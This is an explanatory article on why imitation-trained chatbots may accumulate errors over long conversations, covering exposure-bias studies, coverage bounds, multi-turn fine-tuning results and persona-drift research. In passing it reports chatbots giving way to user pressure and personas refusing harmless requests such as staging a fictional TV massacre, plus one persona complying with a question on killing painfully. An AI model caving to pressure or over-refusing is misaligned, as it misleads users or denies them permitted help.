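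Model A is wrong on 0.1% of prompts and model B on 14%. But log loss adds up over tokens, so model A's loss on a rare prompt is $1{,}000 \times \log 2$, or 693, which averages 0.69 over all prompts. Model B's loss is $\log 1.25$, or 0.22, on the prompts where it can slip, which averages 0.15 over all prompts. Training therefore selects model B, and more data makes that result more certain.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which a single parameter controls the output for two kinds of prompt. After a common prompt, the right tokens are fair coin tosses between 0 and 1, and setting the parameter to 0 reproduces them exactly. After a rare prompt, which has probability $1/T$, every token should be 1, and raising the parameter makes 1s more likely. The rare prompt contributes so much to the log loss that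 training raises the parameter to its maximum, even though this distorts the texts that follow common prompts, which are 99.9% of the total when $T = 1{,}000$. Each token in those texts then has a 50.8% chance of being a 1. The error per token is tiny, but it adds about 8 extra 1s to a typical text, which is half a standard deviation.

None of the tokens in this example depends on the earlier ones, so the model's own text does not contribute to the error. Jiang and colleagues point out that this kind of growth can occur without exposure bias. Correcting the model on its own histories would therefore not address the cause, which is that the log loss heavily weights a few texts to which the model assigns very low probability. A few long authored replies in an odd style could have a similar effect on a chatbot's character. If so, the developer would do better to look for those replies than to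 collect corrections.

### Why a different loss per token would not help

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no loss made up of separate penalties for each token can remove the growth in every case, so replacing the logarithm with a gentler penalty is not a general solution. In their proof, the expert writes the same secret string of $T$ bits after every prompt, and each prompt is a random string of $T$ bits. For each position, the learner must choose a rule that contains a guess at the whole secret string. The rule writes the next bit of its guess, unless the prompt is identical to the guess, in which case it writes an error symbol.

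A learner that used the true string as its guess at every position would fail on only one prompt out of $2^T$. But when the loss is a sum over positions and each position has its own rule, the learner chooses the rule for position 10 from what the expert does at positions 1 to 10, so the rest of its guess can be right only by chance. When later bits don't match the guess, the learner has to switch to a new one, and each new guess adds another prompt on which the finished model fails. On average, its squared error is at least $T/8$ times that of the best model. Knowing the expert's exact probabilities up to the current position doesn't help, and neither does forward training, the interactive method that trains one policy per step.

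The proof requires separate parameters for each position, which language models don't have. It also involves tiny error rates, since the best model fails on one prompt in $2^T$. The proof rules out a fix for quadratic error growth that works in every case, but it doesn't establish that errors grow quadratically in real chatbots.

Methods that compare whole texts can avoid the barrier. One of them, the *ρ-estimator*, compares candidate models by the probabilities they assign to complete texts, and comes within a constant factor of the best model at any length. However, the search is impractical for large sets of models. Jiang and colleagues studied efficient methods for a simple class of models that does not include transformers. These models have two possible tokens and compute their probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. Their algorithm limits the squared error to the order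 of $\sqrt{T}$ times the best model's. For $T = 1{,}000$ the factor is about 32 instead of 1,000, so an $\varepsilon^2$ of 0.001 would become roughly 0.03. They also prove that no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general, on the standard assumption that some problems in the class NP have no efficient randomised solution.

### When plain cloning is enough

Spencer and colleagues had earlier sorted imitation problems into three regimes according to how much covariate shift matters. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert, so plain cloning performs well with enough data and leaves little shift to correct. In the hard regime, the learner can't match the expert, and its errors take it to situations that the demonstrations never include, where someone has to ask the expert what to do.

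Spencer and colleagues call the regime between these the Goldilocks regime. The learner can't match the expert, but the demonstrations include every situation the learner reaches, even if only rarely. The developer can then run the learner in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and give more weight to demonstrations from similar ones, without asking the expert for anything new. This also requires that the expert can recover from a mistake in a single step, which they concede is often a very strong requirement. They also call for new benchmarks that plain cloning can't easily solve.

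How close a chatbot is to the easy regime depends on the expert it imitates. If the expert is the same model with fuller instructions, the chatbot can probably reproduce the expert's replies with a small change to its parameters, and with complete conversations to learn from, the problem should be close to the easy regime. A small model that imitates a skilled human writer is further from it.

### The exposure bias debate

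Text-generation researchers had worried about compounding error, which they called exposure bias, for years before these theorems. In 2015, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed *scheduled sampling*, which replaces some of the author's tokens in the training context with the model's own. The same year, Ranzato and colleagues proposed having the model write whole texts during training and learn from a score for the result. Scheduled sampling resembles DAgger with shared control, except that no expert looks at the altered context, so the target is still the author's next word even if it no longer fits.

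Many similar proposals followed, but few researchers had checked how serious the problem was. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this by comparing how well a model continued human text and its own text. If the problem was serious, the model should do much better with human text. The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either a human text or the model, and scored the next 20 tokens it wrote. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, its scores were less than 1% better after human text.

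A second test measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word were from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so He and colleagues treated a 16-layer model's probabilities as the true ones and trained a 4-layer model on its output. On one of their two distance measures, the small model's error was 1% to 3% larger after its own text than after the large model's. The gap did not widen as the text got longer. Shuffling the words of the preceding text raised the error by almost 90%, but when the small model went on writing after a shuffled passage, its error fell back towards normal, which He and colleagues call *self-recovery*. Human raters also saw little difference between continuations of model-written text and continuations of human text. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated continuations of human text 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.11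 to 0.13 points higher for consistency with what came before.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion three years later. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each passage to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the expert. They measured the error at each token as the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the model's, averaged over the expert's distribution for the next token. Without exposure bias, the total error of a text would be its length times the error rate on human text. The *excess error* is the percentage by which the actual total exceeds this. The excess error depended strongly on the method used to choose each token.

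| Method of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 90% |
| Search for a probable sequence (beam search) | 70% | 81% |
| Random draw from the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Random draw with flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |
| Random draw from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

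The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as nearly quadratic. The excess was still modest. With beam search, the total error was 1.7 times what it would have been without exposure bias, whereas the quadratic bound for a 512-token text allows up to 512 times.

In their study, *perplexity*, the standard measure of how well a model predicts human text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error rate on human text. Its correlation with the error per token on the model's own text was only 0.40. A developer who relied on perplexity would therefore not notice errors accumulating.

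### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that He and colleagues looked at passages of up to about 100 tokens, where an excess that grows with length is hard to see. The distances they used for the next-word test also have a fixed maximum, whereas the logarithm of a ratio has no upper limit. A few tokens that are likely under the expert but nearly impossible under the model can therefore dominate the total of the log ratios.

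The method of choosing tokens also matters. Greedy and beam search tend to get stuck in loops, as the second column of percentages shows. He and colleagues drew tokens at random, which mostly avoids loops. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39% even with random draws.

The choice of expert may matter most. In the next-word test by He and colleagues, the small model had been trained on the large model's output. In the study by Arora and colleagues, the expert had extra training on Wikipedia, and the model under test, GPT-2, apparently did not. As GPT-2 continued from a 50-token Wikipedia prompt, its text probably became less and less like Wikipedia, and the two models' predictions probably differed more. Part of the excess error could therefore arise because GPT-2 was never trained on this expert's output.

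Neither test fully captures what people mean by exposure bias. As He and colleagues admit, a model that ignored the preceding text altogether would easily pass their test, even though it would write very badly.

Later studies also find some accumulation of error. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a modified version of the excess-error measure to assess small models that learn from large ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small image-and-text model's total error on text it is given with its total error on text it generates, and finds that the gap widens with length. This alone does not show that errors lead to more errors, because the gap between the two totals would widen even if the extra error per token stayed the same.

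*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) provides a clearer case from outside language. It tests a model that generates streams of stock-market messages. The distance between the model's output and real data was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 of 500 messages as in the first 25. More training on likelihood did not slow this growth, but training against a second model that judged whole sequences reduced the accumulated excess by 26%.

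### LeCun's argument

The best-known version of this worry comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He argued in 2023 that if each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens is entirely correct is $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially with length. With an error rate of 1%, a 200-token reply would be entirely correct 13% of the time, and a 1,000-token text about once in 23,000 attempts.

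*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the formula is accurate only if errors are independent. If they cluster, the same error rate leaves many more texts without errors. For example, the average error rate is still 1% if 10% of texts have errors in a tenth of their tokens and the other 90% have none. The paper also cites evidence that the error rate can fall at certain points in a text, which is possible because a transformer can attend to what it has already written.

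The formula also treats every error as final. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still makes this assumption, because later tokens can never reduce its measure of the distance between the model's text and a reference text. A mistake that the model retracts in the next sentence therefore counts as much as one it never retracts. This may be reasonable for a password or a phone number, where one wrong character makes the whole result useless, but a chatbot that concedes a point at turn 12 and takes it back at turn 13 has not failed for the rest of the conversation.

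Errors don't compound in LeCun's formula, because the error rate is the same at every token, whatever came before. The same is true of the earlier example of a chatbot that lapses at 2% of turns without drifting.

### What to expect of a well-trained model

The theory gives no reason to expect quadratic growth in lapses for a model that can represent its expert and has learned from complete conversations. If the expert is also consistent, the bound on lapses grows only linearly with the number of turns. The token-level studies suggest that conditioning on its own text raises a model's error by between a few per cent and about 70%. If lapses of character behaved the same way, a chatbot with a 1% lapse rate on the expert's histories would average between 0.5 and 0.85 lapses in 50 turns. In the two-state model, 0.85 lapses corresponds to a recovery chance of a little under 0.6 per turn, which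 is far from the permanent failure that the quadratic bound allows for.

That estimate is unreliable. A concession can differ from a candid reply by only a few words, so a small error per token can accompany a large change in character. A model can also use very different words from its expert and still be candid.

Self-recovery may not carry over to character either. He et al. tested it with shuffled words, and a model trained on ordinary text is likely to return to ordinary text after a garbled passage. A concession is ordinary text, so the same tendency would not lead the model to retract it, and a tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies could even prolong the lapse.

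## What do single-turn examples leave untrained?

Single-turn examples train only a model's first reply. The favourable bounds for behavior cloning assume demonstrations of whole conversations, so they do not cover later replies. Foster and colleagues also assume that the expert demonstrates in the same environment the learner will face, so the examples' author would have to converse with the same kinds of users that the model will meet.

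Training on opening replies alone can't distinguish between some models that behave very differently later in a conversation. Suppose one version of the café adviser is candid throughout, while another is equally candid in its first reply but gives way as soon as the user objects. None of the 5,000 training examples contains an objection, so both versions can assign exactly the same probability to every authored reply, and another 5,000 examples of the same kind wouldn't change that. Which version the developer gets depends on how the model behaved before fine-tuning and on how far the effects of fine-tuning extend to conversation histories the examples don't cover.

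The Hellinger bound still holds for single-turn data, but it limits only how far the model's first reply can differ from the author's, and does not limit later replies.

### Three sources of covariate shift

Unlike a single-turn example, the café adviser's history at turn 13 contains earlier exchanges, new things the user has brought up, and text the model wrote itself.

The multi-turn format matters from the second turn on. Suppose the owner accepts the warning about her loan and calmly asks which coffee supplier to use. Her message would be easy to answer on its own, and the model's earlier reply was candid. But the author has never shown what candour requires after the model has given a warning. The model could repeat the warning, mention it briefly or only answer the question. This difficulty is probably small for many messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study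 of real multi-turn conversations, found that 36.4% of user turns were self-contained, so they could have served as opening messages.

Users also apply pressure, become distressed and change the subject. The owner may get angry, say that she has already promised her sister a job, or ask for help with a divorce. *SPINE* (2026) tests the effect of pressure with conversations of up to 25 turns, in which each challenge is a response to the model's latest reply. A developer can cover some of these situations with single-turn examples that open with an angry or distressed message, but such examples can't easily show a user raising the same objection for the tenth time.

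The model's own replies are the remaining source. No authored example has a history containing a concession like the one the adviser made at turn 12. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* uses the term "context pollution" for the spread of reasoning errors, invented facts and quirks of style from a model's earlier replies to its later ones.

Maiya and colleagues tried something similar with character. They had the original model, without character training, write the first reply, and then had a character-trained model answer the message "Tell me more". After the first training stage, the models answered in character more often than not. Further training on text in which the model reflected on its own character raised the scores to between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. So one reply out of character does not have to lead to another, although in this test the user applied no pressure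 and the conversation history contained only one such reply.

Only the model's own replies can produce compounding error, either directly or through the user, who may push harder after winning a concession.

A developer could measure the three effects by testing the same message after different conversation histories. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model lapses 2% of the time when the message stands alone, 3% after a calm conversation in which the author wrote the assistant's replies, 9% after a heated conversation in which the author wrote them, and 15% after a heated conversation in which the model wrote them. The format then adds 1 percentage point, the user's behaviour 6, and the model's own replies another 6. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison like the last one for tasks such as coding and mathematics. Replacing the assistant's earlier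 replies with a neutral word raised the final score by only 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most tests mix several sources of error. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave five open models school mathematics problems either in one message or spread over several. Spreading out the same information cut accuracy by about 31% or more for every model. The users were cooperative, so pressure can't explain the loss. The format might, but so might the models' own guesses, because they often guessed the missing numbers early and then relied on those guesses.

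Further training of one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, suggests that its own replies mattered. Training on conversations with prepared intermediate replies, which covered the format but not everything the model would encounter, raised its accuracy in the multi-turn version from 44.7% to 60.0%. Training on conversations in which the model wrote those replies itself raised it to 71.7%.

A model can still perform well after a long history. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on conversations that added a new instruction to the same task at each of the first six turns. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell from 8.75 out of 10 at turn 1 to 6.08 at turn 6. At turn 7 a new task began with the whole history still in place, and the score rose to 8.40. The other models also recovered, so most of the decline came from the accumulated instructions rather than the length of the conversation.

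In some cases models even do better later in a conversation. *Point of Order* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to play particular people in simulated civic discussions, with training examples that began mid-conversation. Later turns were often easier to attribute to the right person than early ones. The researchers attribute this to the nearly empty history at the start, which was unlike the training examples. Single-turn examples instead leave a model untrained on the longer histories of later turns.

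### The coverage factor

Training data may include a situation, but much less often than it occurs in use. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the errors that can result. The paper is about tasks with several reasoning steps, but the argument also works for turns in a conversation.

Let $c$ be a kind of history, such as one in which the user is calm or one in which the user is pressing the model. Let $q(c)$ be the share of this kind in the training data and $e(c)$ the model's lapse rate on it. The overall lapse rate on histories like those in training is then

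$$\varepsilon = \sum_c q(c)\,e(c).$$

In use, turn $t$ has a history of kind $c$ with probability $\mu_t(c)$. Adding these probabilities over the $T$ turns of a conversation gives the expected number of turns of that kind. The *coverage factor* is the largest ratio between this number and the kind's share of the training data:

$$C = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

To get the expected number of lapses, we multiply the expected number of turns of each kind by the lapse rate on that kind, and add up the results. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(c)$ then gives the bound:

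$$\sum_c \left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)\right)e(c) \;=\; \sum_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}\;q(c)\,e(c) \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a conversation with the café owner lasts 10 turns, and she is calm for 4 of them and presses the model for 6. The training examples are 90% calm and 10% pressured. Dividing the number of turns of each kind by its share of the training data gives 4/0.9, or about 4.4, for calm turns and 6/0.1, or 60, for pressured ones. The coverage factor is the larger ratio, 60. With a lapse rate of 1% on histories like those in training, the bound is 0.6 lapses per conversation. If the training data had the same mix as the conversation, 40% calm and 60% pressured, both ratios would be 10 and the bound would be 0.1 lapses.

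| Pressured examples in the training data | Coverage factor | Bound on lapses in 10 turns, if $\varepsilon$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 600 | 6 |
| 0% | Infinite | None |

The model reaches the bound of 0.6 if it never lapses with calm users but lapses 10% of the time under pressure. Its lapse rate on test examples with the training mix would still be only 1%. To avoid being misled by that figure, a developer can measure the calm and pressured rates separately, since the expected number of lapses is 4 times the calm rate plus 6 times the pressured rate.

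The coverage factor is never smaller than the number of turns, $T$. The average of the ratios, weighted by each kind of history's share of the training data, is always $T$, so the largest ratio must be at least $T$. In the example, $0.9 \times 4.4 + 0.1 \times 60$ is about 10. So even with perfectly matched data, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. The factor is also closely related to the limit that Spencer and colleagues place on how much more often the learner reaches a situation than the expert does. Pressured turns make up 60% of the conversation and 10% of the training data, a ratio of 6, and multiplying this by 10 turns gives the coverage factor of 60.

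If a kind of history never appears in training, its share is zero, so the factor is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. The model may still behave well on such histories, but the error rate on the training data doesn't show whether it does.

He, Li and colleagues bound the chance of making at least one mistake, and they count only the situations that arise before the first one. The calculation above counts every turn to bound the total number of lapses. The two bounds need different training data. Before a model's first lapse, the history contains no concessions by the model, so authored conversations with calm and pressing users could be enough to keep the first bound finite. The second bound also depends on histories that contain lapses, and if the training data have none, it gives no useful limit on the total.

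The result also assumes that a model's error rate depends only on the kind of history. He, Li and colleagues call the guarantee optimistic because it ignores any extra errors a model makes when a familiar step appears inside a longer task. For the café adviser, the assumption means that a calm question is no harder to answer well at turn 8 than at turn 1. If it is harder at turn 8, calm questions at that turn are a separate kind of history. Single-turn data contain none of them, so the coverage factor is infinite whatever the mix of calm and pressured examples.

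The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One version practised single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, and another practised sequences of operations. Practice on single operations often made the model better at them but did not reliably help with sequences. Practice on sequences helped with sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations. The gap is probably wider in these tasks than it would be for character, because one wrong insertion usually makes the final list wrong, whereas the adviser can be candid at turn 13 whatever it wrote at turn 12.

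### How much the multi-turn format costs

An early experiment suggested that a few conversations could make up for much of what single-turn examples lack. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a 65-billion-parameter language model with no earlier training as a chatbot and fine-tuned it on 1,000 carefully chosen single-turn examples. The model failed to do what the user asked on 6 of 50 single requests (12%) and on 15 of 42 turns in 10 live conversations (36%). In 6 of those conversations, it failed within the first three exchanges.

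The researchers then added 30 dialogues, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A new model trained on all 1,030 examples failed at 1 of 46 turns in conversations that used the same prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Comparing whole conversations, the researchers judged the new model significantly better in 7 and found no difference in 3.

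Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to converse in its original training on ordinary text, and that the dialogues only brought this ability out. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each model was tested in only 10 conversations. These conversations were also live, so some of the failures may have come from the model's own earlier mistakes rather than from the format. A developer today usually starts from a model that has already trained on many conversations, so 30 more dialogues would probably make less difference.

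In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of format more carefully. They took requests from AlpacaEval, a standard test of single-turn replies, and put each one at the end of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The earlier user messages were about related topics, and the final request made sense on its own. GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies, so every model was given the same histories and none was responding to its own mistakes. A second model, GPT-4.1, judged which of two replies to the final request was better.

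The researchers first compared each model's reply in the conversation with GPT-4's reply to the request alone. The resulting win rate can be compared with the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score, for which the model also sees only the request. They then compared each model's reply in the conversation with its own reply to the request alone. In this second comparison, a win rate below 50% means the model did worse in the conversation.

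| Model | Win rate against GPT-4, single request | Win rate against GPT-4, in conversation | Win rate against its own single-turn reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% | 67.7% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | 34.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2% | 36.8% | 38.9% |
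| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7% | 26.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

The ten models in the study were recent or widely used in early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced the strongest of them. When each model's replies in conversation were compared with its own single-turn replies, only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation. Against GPT-4, however, most of the models' win rates fell by only a point or two. This may be because the win rates against GPT-4 correct for the length of the replies, while the comparisons of each model with itself do not. Model judges tend to favour longer replies, so a model that answers more briefly in conversation could score worse than its single-turn replies without giving worse advice.

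Graf and colleagues also tested whether multi-turn training data would close the gap. They started from a version of Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning on mostly single-turn data. To make a conversation, they took a real user's request and had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded requests to go before it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the assistant's replies. In some experiments, they mixed in "self-talk", conversations in which a language model also plays the user and responds to what the assistant just wrote.

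They added the new data through either more supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning, which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Against GPT-4, single request | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
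|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original data | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 conversations, part self-talk | 25.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + the same mixture, cut to one turn | 25.5 | 16.9 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Preference tuning, single-turn data | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 43.8 | 39.1 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
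| + 20,000 conversations, part self-talk | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Before the extra fine-tuning, putting a request at the end of a conversation cut the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 23.9% to 10.0%. After fine-tuning with 10,000 added conversations, that drop shrank from 13.9 points to 1.0. The model's win rate against its own single-turn replies rose by 12.8 points to 42.9%, still below 50%. Quality also declined less over successive turns.

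The fine-tuned model did worse on other tests, losing 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.3 on MMLU. Graf and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes a model depend more on the quality of the models that wrote the data. Preference tuning with the same number of conversations lowered the IFEval score by only 1.1 points and did not lower the MMLU score, but it also produced a smaller gain.

Much of the improvement did not depend on the extra turns. When the researchers cut the mixed conversations down to their first turn, fine-tuning still raised the win rate against the model's own replies by 10.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the full conversations. Against GPT-4, the gain was 6.9 points with the shortened data and 10.7 with the full conversations. More or better chat data apparently helped even without multiple turns, and the multi-turn format added to the gain. Scores on IFEval and MMLU fell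 about as much or more with the shortened data, so the multi-turn format did not cause those losses.

The quality of the earlier replies made little difference. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them instead of GPT-4, the original fine-tuned model's win rate against itself fell from 30.1% to 28.4%. But these were another model's ordinary replies to undemanding requests, so this was a much milder test than making a model take back its own concession.

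TurnWise measures answer quality over at most eight turns, not character. Its simulated users ask related questions and never argue, so it leaves out the pressure the café owner applies and the model's own lapses. A judge who picks the better answer may also miss a change in disposition. A warm, well-organised reply that helps the owner plan her second café could beat a blunt one, even if it no longer mentions that the first is losing money.

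## Do chatbots drift out of character in long conversations?

Chatbots do change over long conversations. A character described in a prompt tends to fade, and the model returns to its ordinary trained manner. That manner can shift too, although in the largest study of real sessions most of the shift appeared early and did not grow. Very few of these studies measure dispositions such as candour or calm, and the measured size of the effect depends heavily on the method used.

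### Ways to measure drift

The most direct way to measure drift is to have a judge, usually another language model, score every reply against a description of the character. For the café adviser, the judge would mark whether each reply states the flaw in the plan plainly and calmly, and the developer would compare how often the replies lapse at early and late turns. However, the user's messages also change, so a higher lapse rate at turn 30 may come from harder messages rather than the longer history.

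Asking the same question at several turns removes this difference, but the question and its answer then become part of the history. A developer who asks the adviser at turn 20 whether the loan is still a bad idea may remind it to be candid for the next ten turns. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, avoid this by asking in a side copy. A separate call to the model contains the same instructions and history plus the probe question, while the real conversation continues without it. They tested models that played people seeking advice, and asked about their values, their way of coping with stress and their motivation. A program converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn $t$ is

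$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos\left(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\right),$$

where $A_0$ is the answer before the conversation, $A_t$ is the answer at turn $t$ and $E$ gives the embedding. Identical answers score 0. This measure needs no judge, but it treats all changes of meaning alike. Changing "the loan is unsound" to "the loan is sound" might move the embedding less than a harmless change of topic or length.

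Researchers can also compare a model after a long session with a fresh one, but this mixes the effect of the session's content with the effect of its length. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the comparison copy meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure as the real session. Its *drift gap* is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the session.

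In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generated each long conversation once, cut it at ten points and put each resulting history before standard test questions. This let them ask hundreds of questions at every point without generating a new conversation for each.

### Errors from judges and simulated users

Some judgements are much easier to automate than others. For *Persistent Personas?*, one of the researchers rated 50 items by hand for each kind of judgement. The judge model's ratings matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal. On five-point ratings of character, they matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. On which of two answers to a general question was better, they matched only 58% of the time, partly because both answers were often equally good.

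Language models used as judges can disagree about whether drift occurred. Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the same replies on a scale from 0 to 3. The average drift gap ranged from −0.12 with one judge to +0.17 with another. The judges agreed more on which models shifted most.

False alarms distort the measured lapse rate most when real lapses are rare. Luo and Laban used a judge to detect *echoing*, in which one model takes over its partner's role. In a sample where echoing was common, human annotators confirmed 97% of the conversations the judge flagged. After the researchers fixed the cause, the annotators found no echoing, but the judge still flagged between 3% and 24% of conversations, depending on the models. Suppose a judge catches every real lapse but also flags 3% of good replies. A chatbot with a true lapse rate of 2% would then appear to lapse about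 5% of the time. If the judge makes more false alarms on longer histories, the measured rate would rise as conversations went on, even if the true rate stayed the same.

Echoing is also a problem with simulated users. In one of Luo and Laban's conversations, a model playing a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning was giving advice by its second message, asking "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Across nine pairings of models, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations. The echoing disappeared when the researchers relabelled the history so that each model saw its own messages as its own and the rest as its partner's.

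A developer who tests the café adviser with a simulated owner should therefore check that the owner still wants the loan at turn 30. If she has started to recommend caution herself, the adviser has no pressure to resist, and the test will underestimate its lapse rate. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed list of user messages. But a scripted user can't push harder after winning a concession, so their method leaves out one way errors could compound.

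### Constant and rising lapse rates

A chatbot can appear to drift even if its lapse rate is constant, when a report counts the conversations that contain a lapse. At 2% per turn, the chance of at least one lapse in $T$ turns is $1 - 0.98^T$, which is 18% for 10 turns, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. A developer could truthfully report that lapses are more than three times as common in 50-turn conversations as in 10-turn ones, measured by the share of conversations affected.

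Now suppose that 18% of conversations contain a lapse by turn 10 and 90% do by turn 50. Of the 82% that reach turn 10 without a lapse, only about one in eight gets through the next 40 turns without one. The chance of a first lapse has therefore risen from about 2% per turn in the first 10 turns to an average of about 5% per turn in the next 40.

This calculation counts only the first lapse in each conversation, so it doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Consider two chatbots that both have a 2% chance of lapsing after a good reply. After a lapse, one still has a 2% chance of lapsing again, while the other lapses in every later reply. Both have at least one lapse in 64% of 50-turn conversations, but the first averages 1 lapsed reply per conversation and the second about 19. To detect compounding error, a developer has to keep scoring after the first lapse and report the share of lapsed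 replies at each stage of the conversation.

Lapses are rare, so measuring drift takes many conversations. If 2% of replies contain a lapse, 200 conversations will produce about four lapses at any given turn, too few to compare turn 1 with turn 50. Pooling the first ten turns and the last ten gives about 40 lapses in each group if the rate is constant, which is enough to notice a doubling. In records of real use, the developer should also compare early and late turns of the same conversations, since people who argue for 50 turns probably differ from people who leave after five.

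### Which character is fading?

A study that reports drift may be evidence of a strong trained character or a weak one, depending on what the model drifts from. Suppose a *system prompt*, a text that a developer places before the conversation, tells a model to speak as a vampire, but after 100 turns the model sounds like an ordinary assistant again. It has returned to the manner it learned in training, which suggests that its trained character is strong compared with the prompt. If a model with no such instruction gradually stops behaving as its developer trained it to, its trained character is weak.

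The first result should worry developers who only write "be candid" in the system prompt, but it is somewhat reassuring for those who train for candour, provided that candour has really become part of the model's default behaviour. But a few thousand authored examples are a small addition to a model's earlier training, and their effect might fade just as a prompted persona does.

The table sorts four studies in this way. In one of them, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), language models debated each other for 20 turns.

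| Study | Character at the start | What it moved towards | Evidence about the trained character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A fictional person, from the prompt | The model's default | Strong |
| Luo and Laban | A client seeking advice, from the prompt | The role of an adviser | Unclear, since relabelling the history removed the effect |
| Ding and colleagues | The model's default | Openly stated preferences and longer replies | Weak in most models |
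| Ko and Geiping, a model debating itself | A debater, from the prompt | A style specific to the model | Fairly strong |
| Ko and Geiping, two different models | A debater, from the prompt | Partly the other model's style | Weak in some models |

### Prompted personas fade into the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each conversation lasted just over 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

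The judge rated each reply on the character's knowledge, its style and staying in role. When users asked for ordinary help, all three ratings had fallen significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the ratings fell significantly only in the last rounds. The café adviser's situation is closer to ordinary help than to an interview, because the owner talks about her business and gives the model little reason to refer to its own character.

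Several measurements show that the personas moved towards the default rather than just becoming erratic. In personality interviews, the models' answers grew more like those of the same models without a persona. The researchers also found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the persona's replies from the default ones at the end of the conversations than at the start. The personas at first refused fewer dangerous requests than the default did, but their refusals also moved towards the default. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, went along with a question about killing someone painfully, but refused the same question after 102 rounds.

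The personas did not return exactly to the models' default behavior. In the interviews, they came to refuse harmless requests more often than the models did without a persona. After 102 rounds, for example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a character from a drama about witchcraft, refused to help stage a massacre for a television show.

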